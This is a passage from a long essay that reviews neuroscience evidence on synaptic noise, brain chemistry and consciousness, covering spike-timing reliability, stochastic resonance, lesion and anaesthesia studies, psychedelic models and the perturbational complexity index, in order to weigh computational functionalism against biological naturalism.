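Neurons can be much more reliable than their synapses. In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) repeatedly injected the same electric current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. When the current was steady, the first impulse came at almost the same moment each time, but by the end of the 0.9-second pulse, the timing of the last impulse varied with a standard deviation of 31 milliseconds. When the current fluctuated like real synaptic input, the neurons could repeat nearly all of their impulses with a standard deviation of less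 than a millisecond.

Schneidman and colleagues (1998) reproduced both results in a model whose ion channels open and close at random. Only a few channels are open when a neuron is close to firing. A steady current can leave the voltage near this point for some time, so one or two chance openings can greatly change when the neuron fires. A sharp fluctuation moves the voltage past this point quickly, which gives chance openings less time to affect the timing.

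The irregular firing of cortical neurons is therefore not proof that the neurons are noisy, because irregular input would have the same effect. But Mainen and Sejnowski's experiment did not measure how reliably synapses release transmitter, because they had blocked the synapses with drugs to study how the neuron itself produces impulses. They expected noise at synapses to make the timing worse, and a precise neuron will pass on whatever noise its synapses deliver.

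In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) studied the part of a living rat's cortex that handles touch from the whiskers, with the synapses working. They found that one extra impulse in a neuron produces about 28 extra impulses in the neurons it connects to. Those impulses can cause others in turn, so the network amplifies tiny differences. Presumably one vesicle more or less can sometimes start this amplification. From their measurements, they calculated that the amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, several times the effect of a typical input, and that these fluctuations carry no information.

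London and colleagues see two ways for a brain to compute reliably despite this noise. It could use large, fast bursts of input that stand out from the noise, but such bursts were very rare in the recordings. Or it could use a rate code, in which the number of impulses neurons fire over some period matters but their exact timing doesn't. London and colleagues think the cortex mostly uses a rate code. If so, the brain's computation can't depend on the exact pattern of impulses, because the same pattern would hardly ever occur twice. That fits the view that chance events at synapses are an implementation detail, at least for computation.

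### How noise can help a weak signal

The brain might use noise in some places even if it must overcome noise in others. The best-known way to use noise is stochastic resonance, in which moderate noise helps a system with a threshold respond to a signal too weak to reach the threshold by itself.

Suppose a neuron fires whenever its input is above 10 units, and a weak signal rises and falls between 2 and 8. Without random fluctuations, the neuron never fires. With fluctuations that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the total is above 10 about 16% of the time when the signal is at its peak. This almost never happens when the signal is at its lowest, so the neuron's firing follows the signal. Fluctuations a quarter of that size would be too small to help. Fluctuations ten times larger would make the neuron fire 46% of the time at the peaks and 34% at the troughs, and the signal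 would be hard to pick out.

Noise can also give a group of neurons a graded response. If 100 neurons each have a threshold of 10 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 2, a signal of 8 makes about 16 of them fire at any moment, and a signal of 9 makes about 31 fire. Without noise, none would fire in either case.

In both examples, something else could replace the noise. A neuron with a threshold of 5 would detect the weak signal without noise. And 100 noiseless neurons with thresholds spread around 10, with a standard deviation of 2, would give the same counts of 16 and 31, because fixed differences between cells would replace the random events within them.

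Researchers have found effects like this in the touch receptors of crayfish, in human balance, and in paddlefish, which find plankton by sensing electric fields. In many such experiments the researchers added the noise themselves, so the results show that a nervous system can benefit from noise, but not that it benefits from its own. McDonnell and Ward (2011) propose the broader term "stochastic facilitation" for research on any constructive role of biologically relevant noise. They also warn that the theoretical and experimental work on stochastic resonance has not been fully reconciled.

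### Swapping out a living neuron's noise

A stronger test is to remove a neuron's own noise and see what the neuron can no longer do. Alan Dorval and John White did this in 2005 with stellate cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region important for memory and navigation. When these cells are close to firing, their voltage rises and falls several times a second. White and colleagues (1998), in *Noise from voltage-gated ion channels may influence neuronal dynamics*, had already built a model of the cells in which random openings of ion channels increased their sensitivity to weak rhythmic input.

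Dorval and White used a drug to block a sodium current that the slow oscillation depends on. A computer then continuously measured the cell's voltage and injected the current that the blocked channels would have supplied. The oscillation came back when the computer simulated channels that opened and closed at random, but not when it supplied a smooth current without that randomness.

This is probably the clearest evidence that random molecular events do something in a living neuron that their average cannot do. But the events were the openings of ion channels, and randomness in transmitter release may not be useful in the same way. The oscillation's dependence on noise may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because a cell membrane passes some frequencies more easily than others and can turn plain noise into something that looks like a rhythm. Such a rhythm would stop when the noise did.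 The experiment also did not test whether an animal remembers or navigates worse without the oscillation.

Models of the same cells suggest that the noise doesn't have to come from any particular source. In *Stochastically Gating Ion Channels Enable Patterned Spike Firing*, a model neuron fired in clusters, as real stellate cells do, when its channels opened at random, but not when smooth averages replaced the random openings. *Control of clustered action potential firing in a mathematical model* added noise from outside the channels to a model of the smooth kind, and the clusters and the slow changes in voltage still appeared.

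*Heterogeneous stochastic bifurcations explain intrinsic oscillatory patterns in entorhinal cortical stellate cells* used 155 models with different mixes of ion channels. The researchers deleted one type of channel at a time while adding noise at several strengths. Oscillations survived most of the deletions, but they never appeared without the persistent sodium current, a small current that keeps flowing near the firing threshold. In these models, nothing else can replace that current, but the noise can come from any source.

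Dorval and White's experiment on real neurons supports the same conclusion. A computer program generated the random channel openings that restored the oscillation, and the neuron responded to them as it had to its own.

### Noise as a way of weighing possibilities

Some neuroscientists think chance plays a much larger part in how the brain works. An animal often has to act on ambiguous evidence, and to do that well it needs some idea of how likely each possibility is. According to the neural sampling hypothesis, a brain can represent these probabilities by moving randomly among the possibilities and spending more time on the more likely ones.

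Suppose a shape in the fog could be a dog or a fox, and a network has one pattern of activity for each. At every step, noise switches the network from "dog" to "fox" with probability 0.03, and from "fox" to "dog" with probability 0.07. In the long run, the network spends 0.07 / (0.03 + 0.07) = 70% of its time in the "dog" pattern. That share of time represents a 70% chance of a dog, although no single neuron stands for the number 0.7. Without noise, the network would stay in one pattern.

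Here the noise has to have the right odds. A neuromodulator that doubled both switching probabilities would leave the balance at 70% "dog", though the network would reach it sooner. One that doubled only the chance of switching from "dog" to "fox" would lower the balance to 54%. So chemistry could change the probabilities the network assigns to "dog" and "fox" by changing the odds of random events. But any source of chance with the right odds would produce the same balance, as with Putnam's probabilistic automaton.

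The sampling hypothesis would explain why the brain's activity keeps changing when the scene doesn't, but there are simpler explanations. The activity may look random because it is efficiently coded, as any efficiently coded message does to someone who doesn't know the code. Animals may also behave inconsistently because their brains use rough approximations, which can turn small differences in the situation into different choices. Even if the brain samples, the randomness might come mainly from networks amplifying small differences, and only indirectly from vesicles.

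*Exploiting noise as a resource for computation and learning* applies similar ideas to networks of noisy artificial neurons, and mentions creativity and unpredictability among the benefits that noise may have for real brains. A hare that zigzags unpredictably, for example, is harder for a hawk to catch. But the zigzags only have to be unpredictable to the hawk, so a complicated fixed rule would work just as well as true chance.

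A low probability of transmitter release may be useful even if the randomness of release is not. Cells adjust their release probabilities, so a low one may serve to keep vesicles in reserve or limit how strongly one neuron affects another. A synapse that released transmitter on exactly three impulses out of every ten, in a fixed order, would have the same average as one that released it at random 30% of the time, and might do those jobs equally well.

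### How exact does the chemistry have to be?

Chemistry also differs from one brain to another, and some of the best research on how much this matters comes from studies of lobsters. The neuroscientist Eve Marder studies a small group of neurons that drives part of the lobster's stomach. These neurons fire in bursts, always in the same order, and researchers can find the same ones in every animal.

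Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated a simplified version of this circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to overwhelm the receiving neuron. They also used five or six versions of each neuron, with different mixes of ion channels. They simulated every combination, for a total of 20,250,000 circuits.

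About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues used recordings from 99 lobsters to work out a normal range for 15 features of the rhythm, such as how long each burst lasts. Only 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%, were in the normal range on all 15, and even these could be very different from one another. All but one of the synapses could have any of the strengths tested, including zero, as long as the rest of the circuit made up for it.

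The exception was a synapse between the two neurons that fire after the pacemaker. It was weak in 99.9% of the successful circuits, as it is in real lobsters. So not every chemistry works. In the circuits that failed, some neurons fell silent or fired continuously, and others burst irregularly or in the wrong order. Prinz and colleagues add that a real circuit also has to work under the influence of various neuromodulators, which could rule out more combinations.

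Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models is the right way to find out how real circuits are built. A computer can try combinations that would never occur in a lobster. But Prinz and colleagues could also point to measurements from living tissue, in which the density of the same channel in the same neuron differed severalfold between animals, so at least some of the variability is real.

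Circuits that behave alike in normal conditions may respond differently when something goes wrong. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* took 100 models of the same circuit, with similar rhythms but different settings, and changed the settings at random by up to 100%. Larger changes stopped the rhythm more often, and some models were more fragile than others. All 100 tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their neurons' ion channels.

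For this circuit, a good balance between the settings matters more than the exact strength of most synapses. If human brains are similar, two people with noticeably different chemistry could have much the same patterns of brain activity on an ordinary day but react differently to a drug or a fever. That would be another reason to doubt that a particular experience needs one exact set of chemical values, unless small chemical differences change experience without changing brain activity.

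### An error compared with what?

As von Neumann noticed, a component's output is an error only by comparison with what he called its "attributed function". Suppose a component is supposed to repeat its input, yes or no, but gives the opposite answer 90% of the time. The same component, with no physical change, would be right 90% of the time if its function were to reverse its input.

A computer's designers decide what each part is supposed to do. In living things, natural selection can sometimes play a similar role. A heart that doesn't pump is failing at what hearts evolved to do. What a release site evolved to do is harder to say. If its function is to pass on every impulse, it makes mistakes 70% of the time, but if its function is to pass on about three in ten, or to supply random samples, the same behaviour may contain no mistakes.

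This is even harder to settle for consciousness, because nobody has a list of the features a brain must have to produce experience, whereas Prinz and colleagues could check their models against 15 measurements from real lobsters. Someone who says that noise is only an error in how the brain carries out the conscious computation assumes that the right computation is noise-free. A computational functionalist could instead say that the noise is part of the computation and that a machine would need it too.

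So useful noise is not, by itself, a problem for computational functionalism. If a noiseless copy of a brain lacked some ability, its builders could add random numbers, as Dorval and White did, or vary the thresholds of its parts, and see whether the ability came back. If it did, someone who still thought chemical noise essential to experience would need to explain what the noise contributes apart from its effect on which neurons fire and when.

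## Which brain chemicals does consciousness depend on?

Researchers can test whether a brain chemical matters to consciousness by removing it, restoring it or changing how strongly it acts. Animals can't describe their experience, so most animal studies measure wakefulness, using movement and the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Studies of anaesthesia often use the righting reflex, a rodent's tendency to roll back onto its feet. Neither wakefulness nor this reflex is the same as experience, since sleeping people can have vivid dreams and some patients with severe brain damage open their eyes every morning but show no sign of awareness.

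### People born without noradrenaline

Noradrenaline is a neuromodulator that reaches almost the whole brain, mostly from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells. Neurons make it from dopamine using the enzyme dopamine beta-hydroxylase. A few people are born without a working version of this enzyme, so they make no noradrenaline. *Phenotypes and Genotypes of Inherited Disorders of Biogenic Amine Neurotransmitter Metabolism* counts 25 such patients in the medical literature. Their blood pressure drops severely when they stand up, but their cognitive development is normal, and nobody doubts that they are conscious.

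*Arousal, exploration and the locus coeruleus-norepinephrine system* (Jepma, 2011) compared five of these patients with ten healthy people of similar age, sex and estimated IQ. The patients took the tests once on droxidopa, a drug that the body can turn into noradrenaline without needing the missing enzyme, and once off it. Off the drug, three had no detectable noradrenaline in their blood. The other two seemed to have traces, but this was probably measurement error, since a breakdown product of noradrenaline was below 1% of its normal level.

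Even off the drug, the patients searched pictures, compared tones and spotted targets about as well as the healthy group. Upsetting pictures distracted them from a memory task to the usual degree. This was surprising because a drug that blocks some noradrenaline receptors makes healthy people less distractible in this task.

The one clear difference was in the attentional blink. In the test for it, people watch a rapid stream of letters, each lasting about a tenth of a second, and try to report two digits hidden among them. They often miss the second digit if it comes 200 to 400 milliseconds after the first. The blink lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points in the healthy group and by 33.5 in the patients off the drug. Only four patients took this test, and none differed significantly from the healthy group individually. But in three of the four, the drug reduced the blink by more than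 practice could explain. The patients also have too much dopamine, because they can't convert it, but Jepma argues that extra dopamine should have made the blink smaller.

So a person can be conscious without noradrenaline, at least if their brain developed without it. Such a brain has had a lifetime to adapt, so losing noradrenaline suddenly might be worse. Jepma suggests that other neuromodulators have taken over its functions. If so, this fits the functionalist view that more than one thing can fill the same role, though everything that fills it here is still a brain chemical.

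### Destroying the cells that keep animals awake

Animal experiments can remove several modulators at once. In *Effects of Saporin-Induced Lesions of Three Arousal Populations*, Blanco-Centurion, Gerashchenko and Shiromani (2007) used a separate toxin to kill each of three groups of cells in rats: acetylcholine cells in the basal forebrain, histamine cells in the hypothalamus, and noradrenaline cells in the locus coeruleus. Neuroscientists had long thought all three groups keep the brain awake. Three weeks later, the rats were awake for as much of the day as before, although they slept more around the time the lights went out.

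The toxins probably left some cells alive. In the same kind of experiment with 44 rats, the triple lesion destroyed about 89% of the acetylcholine cells, 75% of the histamine cells and 93% of the noradrenaline cells (Blanco-Centurion and Shiromani, 2008, *Effects of lesions of three downstream targets of orexin/hypocretin neurons*). Acetylcholine cells elsewhere in the brain were not targeted. Three weeks is also long enough for a brain to recover from some of the damage.

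Grady, Boes and Geerling (2022), in *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*, reviewed experiments on one chemical at a time and concluded that no single modulator, and no single group of cells that makes one, is necessary for wakefulness. People with classic narcolepsy have almost no orexin, another wake-promoting chemical. Their sleep is broken up, but they are awake for a largely normal amount of time. When researchers killed about 85% of the histamine cells in mice, the animals' sleep and waking became more fragmented but kept their daily cycle, according to *Genetic lesioning of histamine neurons increases sleep–wake fragmentation*.

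Such experiments can easily mislead, as they did with serotonin. Mice with almost no serotonin in the brain were awake more than other mice, apparently because they had trouble keeping warm. In a cage at 33°C they slept and woke normally. Their extra wakefulness at lower temperatures had suggested that serotonin promotes sleep.

The evidence on dopamine is less complete. Mice that can't make it are awake and respond to their surroundings, though they hardly move and soon die without treatment. Nobody has recorded their EEG over long periods, so it isn't clear whether they are awake for a normal amount of time. Silencing one group of dopamine neurons in normal mice cuts their waking time by about 30%.

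Drugs that block acetylcholine can change the EEG without a matching change in behaviour. After a moderate dose of atropine, people have a slow EEG and do badly at complex mental tasks, but they stay awake and can hold a conversation. High doses can cause a coma. Atropine blocks only one of the two families of acetylcholine receptors, so these effects don't show what would happen if all acetylcholine signalling stopped.

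The brain can sometimes do without one chemical but not without the whole group it belongs to, so removing a single chemical is weak evidence about whether the brain needs the group. The rats with triple lesions still had orexin, dopamine and serotonin, as well as glutamate and GABA, which carry most of the brain's fast signals. Researchers can't test whether consciousness survives without glutamate or GABA, because removing either from the whole brain would stop nearly all brain activity.

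### Where damage causes a coma

Some brainstem injuries abolish wakefulness. In the 1930s, the physiologist Frédéric Bremer found that cats developed a sleep-like EEG after a cut through the midbrain, but kept their normal cycle of sleep and waking after a cut between the brain and the spinal cord. Later experimenters narrowed the critical region to a small part of the upper brainstem, where moving the cut by a few millimetres determined whether the EEG was normal or comatose. The injuries that cause coma in people overlap in much the same place.

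In 2011 Patrick Fuller and colleagues injected a toxin around the parabrachial nucleus of rats. This cluster of cells in this region mainly uses glutamate for its fast signals. The rats became unresponsive, and their EEG slowed to less than one wave a second. Large lesions of the basal forebrain, which receives signals from the parabrachial nucleus, had the same effect. Extensive lesions of the thalamus, a large relay station in the middle of the brain, had little effect.

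Grady and colleagues think this experiment needs replicating. The toxin was meant for cells with orexin receptors, but it also killed the neurons around them. Other researchers had damaged the parabrachial nucleus on both sides in studies of taste and breathing, and none reported a coma. Mice whose parabrachial neurons can't release glutamate sleep somewhat more than usual, but they don't fall into a coma.

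A cut does far more harm than the loss of any one cell type, and there are two main explanations. Many groups of cells may keep the brain awake together, so that only damage to all of them causes a coma, or there may be one crucial group that nobody has yet tested properly. Grady and colleagues lean towards the crucial group because the boundary between harmless and disastrous cuts is so sharp. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury*, a review from October 2025, doubts that anyone will be able to single out one class of neurons that sets the level of consciousness. Researchers are also looking beyond the familiar modulators. In *Pharmacological and non-pharmacological methods of inducing wakefulness activate distinct neural populations*, Maciel, Malcey and colleagues (2026) found that two wake-promoting drugs activate different neurons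 in mice than staying awake without drugs does.

A coma caused by a brainstem cut is weak evidence about chemistry, because the cut stops impulses from reaching the rest of the brain and so also stops the release of chemicals they would have triggered there. The coma shows that the forebrain needs some kind of input from below the cut to stay awake, but not whether that input has to be chemical.

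### Waking a rat that is still under anaesthesia

In 2018, Dinesh Pal and colleagues kept rats under sevoflurane, an anaesthetic gas, and used a thin probe to deliver carbachol into the cortex. Carbachol activates the same receptors as acetylcholine. When they delivered it to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, the rats woke up although they were still breathing the gas.

Whether the rats woke depended on both the drug and where it was delivered. Carbachol in the parietal cortex, further back, made the EEG look more awake, but the rats stayed unconscious. Noradrenaline had the same limited effect in both areas. A later analysis of the recordings, *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity*, found that carbachol weakened the slow waves typical of anaesthesia whether or not the rat woke up, so weaker slow waves do not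 guarantee that an animal is awake.

Carbachol is a synthetic drug that the brain doesn't make, so at least some of acetylcholine's effects don't require acetylcholine itself. But the rats' own acetylcholine may have contributed to the result, because carbachol also raised its level in the prefrontal cortex, as *Carbachol and Nicotine in Prefrontal Cortex Have Differential Effects on Sleep-Wake States* notes. Carbachol also still needs real receptors in living neurons.

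Altering signalling by transmitters other than acetylcholine can also help bring animals out of anaesthesia. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation of Glutamatergic Neurons in the Supramammillary Nucleus*, sped up recovery from sevoflurane by activating glutamate neurons deep in the brain. Blocking GABA receptors on certain brainstem neurons rouses mice and rats from deep isoflurane anaesthesia. *Genetic and Molecular Regulation of Neuronal Excitability in Anesthesia and Pain*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which manipulating a group of thalamic neurons could hasten anaesthesia or reverse it. With these neurons inhibited, mice given propofol lost the righting reflex after an average of 127 seconds instead of 176, and regained it after 3,126 seconds instead of 1,568. When the experimenters used light to make some of the neurons fire, the mice roused within seconds,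 while still receiving the drug.

According to the review, a circuit that can overcome an anaesthetic is not necessarily where the anaesthetic acts, just as a loud alarm can wake someone who took a sleeping pill. The review also notes that an animal can right itself only if it can move.

### One altered amino acid

Researchers can find where an anaesthetic works by altering its suspected target and checking whether the drug still acts. The injected anaesthetics etomidate and propofol strengthen the effect of GABA on GABA-A receptors. These receptors are channels made of several protein subunits, and the N265M mutation replaces a single amino acid in one type of subunit.

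In mutant mice, the different effects of these two drugs can be separated. *Isoflurane Potentiation of GABAA Receptors Is Reduced but Not Eliminated* reports that experiments of this kind link receptors with the beta-2 subunit to sedation, and those with the beta-3 subunit to loss of the righting reflex and of the reflex to pull a paw away from a pinch. *Changes in Memory, Sedation, and Receptor Kinetics* found that etomidate strongly sedated ordinary mice but had little effect on mice with the beta-2 mutation. The effect on memory is also separate. *Mapping the contribution of β3-containing GABAA receptors* found that propofol still stopped beta-3 mutants from forming memories.

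These experiments trace a change in behaviour to an unusually small change in a molecule, but they only show how the drug acts. The mutant mice are awake and active, so wakefulness doesn't depend on the usual amino acid at that position. Both kinds of mutant do have poorer memories, though, even without drugs.

Other anaesthetics work differently. The beta-3 mutation only partly protects mice from isoflurane, which must therefore have other targets. Ketamine mainly blocks NMDA receptors, which respond to glutamate. *Effects of ketamine and propofol on muscarinic plateau potentials* (January 2025) says that the known actions of propofol and ketamine don't seem to fully explain how either drug alters consciousness.

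Drugs with different targets may disturb the same larger process. According to the global neuronal workspace theory, people become aware of something when activity spreads from the sensory areas to the front of the brain and amplifies itself there, a process called ignition. Li, Zhao and Dan (2026), in *Catecholamine modulation of frontal cortical ignition during wakefulness, sleep and anesthesia*, tested this spread in groups of five to eight mice by activating the visual cortex with light and measuring the response in a frontal area. Under 2% isoflurane, the response in the visual cortex was 52% of its waking size and the frontal response was 26%. Ketamine also greatly reduced the frontal response but had no significant effect on the visual one.

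Both drugs also suppressed the neurons that release dopamine and acetylcholine. In awake mice, Li and colleagues found that more of the signal reached the front when they activated dopamine neurons and less reached it when they silenced them. Activating or silencing noradrenaline neurons made no significant difference, which is consistent with the evidence from patients who live without noradrenaline.

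If the workspace theory is right, these results suggest that an anaesthetic removes consciousness by stopping signals from spreading, whichever molecule it acts on. That would fit functionalism. But the mice could not report any experience, and a burst of light on the cortex is not normal vision. The frontal cortex also responds differently across unconscious states. The same light strongly inhibits it in dreamless sleep, but that inhibition is largely absent under either anaesthetic.

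### Changing what people see

Drugs can change what people experience without making them unconscious. In *Noradrenaline Modulates Visual Perception and Late Visually Evoked Activity*, Gelbard-Sagiv, Magidov and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a drug that raises noradrenaline signalling, a drug that lowers it, or a placebo, and showed them faint images. The volunteers saw the same images better when noradrenaline was higher. They became better at telling whether an image was there, not just more willing to say yes. Magidov told The Jewish Press (2018) that the first stages of visual processing are quite automatic, and that noradrenaline affects later processing in the cortex, which determines whether the image reaches consciousness.

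Patients without noradrenaline can still see well, so it presumably adjusts how strong an image has to be before people notice it. It may raise this threshold in some cases and lower it in others. Propranolol, which blocks one type of noradrenaline receptor, made rats worse at seeing faint patterns in *Noradrenaline Improves Behavioral Contrast Sensitivity via the β-Adrenergic Receptor* (Mizuyama, Soma and colleagues, 2016). But in *Noradrenaline modulates neuronal and perceptual visual detectability via β-adrenergic receptor* (2021), rats got better at a visual detection task when researchers put propranolol directly onto the visual cortex.

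GABA affects how fast experience changes. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different picture, and the viewer's experience switches between the two even though the pictures stay the same. van Loon, Knapen and colleagues (2013), in *GABA shapes the dynamics of bistable perception*, used this and two other illusions in which a constant image seems to change. Experience switched less often in people with more GABA in the visual cortex, and in people who took lorazepam, a sedative that strengthens GABA's effect on its receptors.

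The comparison between people shows only a correlation, but the lorazepam result suggests that GABA signalling is part of the cause. If so, an ordinary chemical difference between two healthy people may contribute to a difference in their experience. That difference seems to be in timing, since nothing suggests that people with less GABA see different pictures.

Atomoxetine, which raises noradrenaline, speeds up the switching. In *Catecholamines alter the intrinsic variability of cortical population activity and perception*, people watched a moving pattern that seems to rotate first one way and then the other. They saw it reverse more often on atomoxetine than on a placebo or on donepezil, which raises acetylcholine. In models of these illusions, two groups of neurons inhibit each other, and switching speeds up when excitation grows relative to inhibition. Lorazepam and atomoxetine could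 have opposite effects because they push this balance in opposite directions.

Lorazepam can also keep an image out of awareness altogether. In *GABAA agonist reduces visual awareness*, van Loon, Scholte and colleagues showed people a figure followed immediately by a second image that made the figure hard to see. People on lorazepam noticed fewer of the figures.

### Psychedelics and a number for each brain region

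Psychedelics cause some of the most dramatic changes in experience of any drug, and most of the effect seems to depend on the serotonin 2A receptor, which psilocybin and LSD both activate. If people first take ketanserin, which blocks this receptor, the drugs have little or none of their usual effect. Franz Vollenweider and colleagues showed this for psilocybin in 1998, and Katrin Preller and colleagues showed it for LSD in 2017. Because LSD also acts on many other receptors, this is good evidence that psychedelic experiences require the 2A receptor. But people who take only ketanserin remain conscious, so the receptor isn't needed for consciousness itself.

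Gustavo Deco and colleagues built a computer model in 2018 to explain how activating one receptor could change activity across the whole brain. The model divides the brain into regions, joined by connections measured in human brain scans. Each region turns its input into output, and LSD changes the gain, which is how steeply the output rises as the input grows. In simplified form:

output = gain × (input − threshold)

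gain = 1 + s × D

D is the density of serotonin 2A receptors in the region, which Deco and colleagues took from a map of real brains. The number s is the strength of the drug, which is the same in every region. Suppose the input is 8 and the threshold is 5. Without the drug, s is 0 and the output is 3. If s is 0.2, the output rises to 3.6 in a region where D is 1, and to 4.2 in a region where D is 2. Regions with more receptors therefore change more, and they pass the change on to their neighbours.

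Deco and colleagues first fitted the model to scans of people on a placebo. They then changed only s, which improved the model's fit to scans of the same people on LSD. The fit was worse when they shuffled the receptor densities among the regions or used a map of a different serotonin receptor.

This model represents the receptor with only one number per region, and a defender of computation would like to treat every modulator this way. But Deco and colleagues needed to know the brain's chemistry to get those numbers right, and they were predicting patterns in brain scans, not experiences. No one thinks the computer running the model hallucinated. A functionalist would say this is because a few numbers per region leave out nearly all of the brain's organisation, while Searle would say that a more detailed model would not hallucinate either.

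### Does a drug effect show what consciousness is?

Together, these studies show beyond reasonable doubt that changes in brain chemistry cause changes in consciousness, but it doesn't follow that consciousness must be partly chemical.

Neither a dose-dependent effect nor a change in the content of experience shows that a chemical is a constitutive condition. Blood supply has both kinds of effect, but it is an enabling condition. When a pilot turns sharply and blood drains from the head, colours fade first, then the edges of the visual field go dark, and then the pilot passes out. The further blood flow falls, the more it affects what the pilot sees, and eventually whether the pilot experiences anything at all. Yet hardly anyone thinks blood flow is part of what seeing a colour is.

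Staying conscious without a chemical doesn't prove that the chemical is never part of experience, because something else may substitute for it. Miller made this argument about neural activity in general. Noradrenaline, for example, might be part of what alertness feels like in most people, while something else takes its place in patients who have none.

Functionalists and biological naturalists would both have predicted these results. Functionalists would say that a drug that alters the brain's chemistry also alters its computation, and therefore the experience, while biological naturalists would say that the drug interferes with the living processes that consciousness depends on.

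Bayes's rule puts a number on how little this evidence can do. It says:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if biological naturalism is true ÷ its probability if functionalism is true)

Suppose someone thinks biological naturalism and functionalism are equally likely, and expects drugs to alter consciousness with a probability of 0.99 if biological naturalism is true and 0.95 if functionalism is true. These figures are made up. Learning that drugs do alter consciousness should raise that person's confidence in biological naturalism from 50% to about 51%. Thousands of similar studies would add little, because someone who already knows that many drugs alter consciousness expects the next one to do so on either view.

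A better test would separate the chemistry from the activity it produces. If a drug changed someone's experience while every neuron went on firing exactly as before, no account based only on firing could be right. None of these studies comes close to showing that. Wherever researchers measured brain activity alongside perception or wakefulness, the two changed together, which would happen whether the drugs worked only by changing which neurons fire and when or the chemistry also contributed something more. And because a person's report depends on neurons that control the mouth or the hand, someone whose neurons fired exactly as before could never tell the experimenter that their experience had changed.

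The substitutions, such as carbachol for acetylcholine, are further evidence that consciousness doesn't need one exact set of molecules, although every substitute was acting in a living brain.

These studies also don't test whether consciousness needs randomness. Some slowly shifted the brain's chemical state by changing how much of a chemical was present or how strongly receptors responded to it. Others compared people and animals whose chemistry differs. In all of them, vesicles kept releasing their contents at random. A brain whose synapses released exactly their average amount of transmitter every time might react to propofol or LSD in much the same way, but nobody has been able to make one.

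## Does randomness in brain activity go with conscious experience?

Researchers can also measure how variable brain activity is overall, without tracking individual chemicals, when people are awake, asleep, under anaesthesia or hallucinating. Some results seem to link consciousness to disorder and others to order, partly because researchers are measuring different things.

### The perturbational complexity index

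The best-tested measure is the perturbational complexity index, or PCI, which Casali and colleagues (2013) introduced in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. They started from the idea that in a conscious brain many areas affect one another while still doing different things. To get a PCI value, researchers go through five steps:

1. They hold a magnetic coil against the scalp and send a brief pulse, which makes neurons in the cortex underneath fire. An EEG records the brain's response for 300 milliseconds.
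2. They repeat the pulse about 150 times and average the recordings.
3. From the average, a computer estimates the activity at many places in the cortex. It writes a 1 for each place and moment where the pulse had a statistically significant effect, and a 0 everywhere else.
4. A compression algorithm, similar to the ones that make zip files, counts how many distinct patterns it needs to describe this grid of 1s and 0s.
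5. They divide the count by roughly what a random grid with the same share of 1s would need.

The last two steps amount to this formula:

PCI = c × log₂ L / (L × H)

Here c is the number of distinct patterns and L is the number of entries in the grid. H is the entropy, which depends on the share of 1s, p:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is 1 when half the entries are 1s and about 0.08 when only 1% are. Without this correction, a brain could score higher just because the pulse activated more of it. If H is 0.08 or less, researchers set PCI to 0, because the statistical test could mark 1% of the entries as 1s by mistake.

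A brain can score low because the response stays close to the coil, or because it spreads widely but is much the same everywhere, which makes the grid easy to compress. Casali and colleagues saw both patterns in one volunteer, who scored 0.51 when awake. In deep sleep, the same pulse caused a brief local response and a score of 0.21. A stronger pulse set off a large, slow wave across much of the cortex, but the score rose only to 0.23.

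These are the ranges that Casali and colleagues found:

| State | PCI |
|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep (non-REM) sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam, deep sedation | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state (eyes open, no sign of awareness) | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state (some purposeful behaviour) | 0.32–0.49 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware, but able to move only the eyes) | 0.51–0.62 |

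One sleeper had a PCI of 0.46 during REM sleep and reported a dream on waking. PCI can therefore be high when someone is conscious but not responding to the outside world.

The usual PCI cut-off is 0.31. It comes from *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), in which researchers tested PCI first on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, then on patients who couldn't. Of 38 minimally conscious patients, 36 scored above the cut-off, but so did 9 of 43 patients diagnosed as vegetative. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020), Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues repeated the test in Moscow and found high scores in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 unresponsive ones. Six months later, one of those four had become minimally conscious, and two others had not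 improved. The vegetative or unresponsive patients who scored high may have been conscious all along, but nobody has an independent way to check.

PCI doesn't follow every chemical change. According to the expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, people made unresponsive by ketamine scored between 0.35 and 0.55, and ketamine at such doses typically causes vivid dreams. Tiagabine, which leaves more GABA in the synapse, lowered PCI to a level between waking and unconsciousness without any obvious change in consciousness. So a somewhat lower score doesn't always mean someone is less conscious.

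### What averaging leaves out

Suppose a pulse always adds 5 microvolts to the EEG at a certain moment, while unrelated activity varies at random with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts. The response is hard to see in a single recording. In the average of 150 recordings, the standard deviation of the random part shrinks to 10/√150, or about 0.8 microvolts, and the response stands out.

PCI therefore measures the part of the response that is the same every time. Casali and colleagues designed it this way so that noise and muscle activity would have little effect on the score. If a brain responded to every pulse with a rich pattern unrelated to the one before, the patterns would cancel out in the average and the score would be close to zero. A random grid in step 3 would score about 1, but averaging removes random activity before it reaches the grid.

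So the high scores of conscious people are evidence that consciousness goes with a complex, repeatable response, not that it goes with randomness. They don't show that a brain could do without randomness either, because averaging removes noise from the recording, not from the brain. In stochastic resonance, for example, noise causes extra impulses more often when the signal is strong, so those impulses would show up in the average.

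### More varied activity on psychedelics

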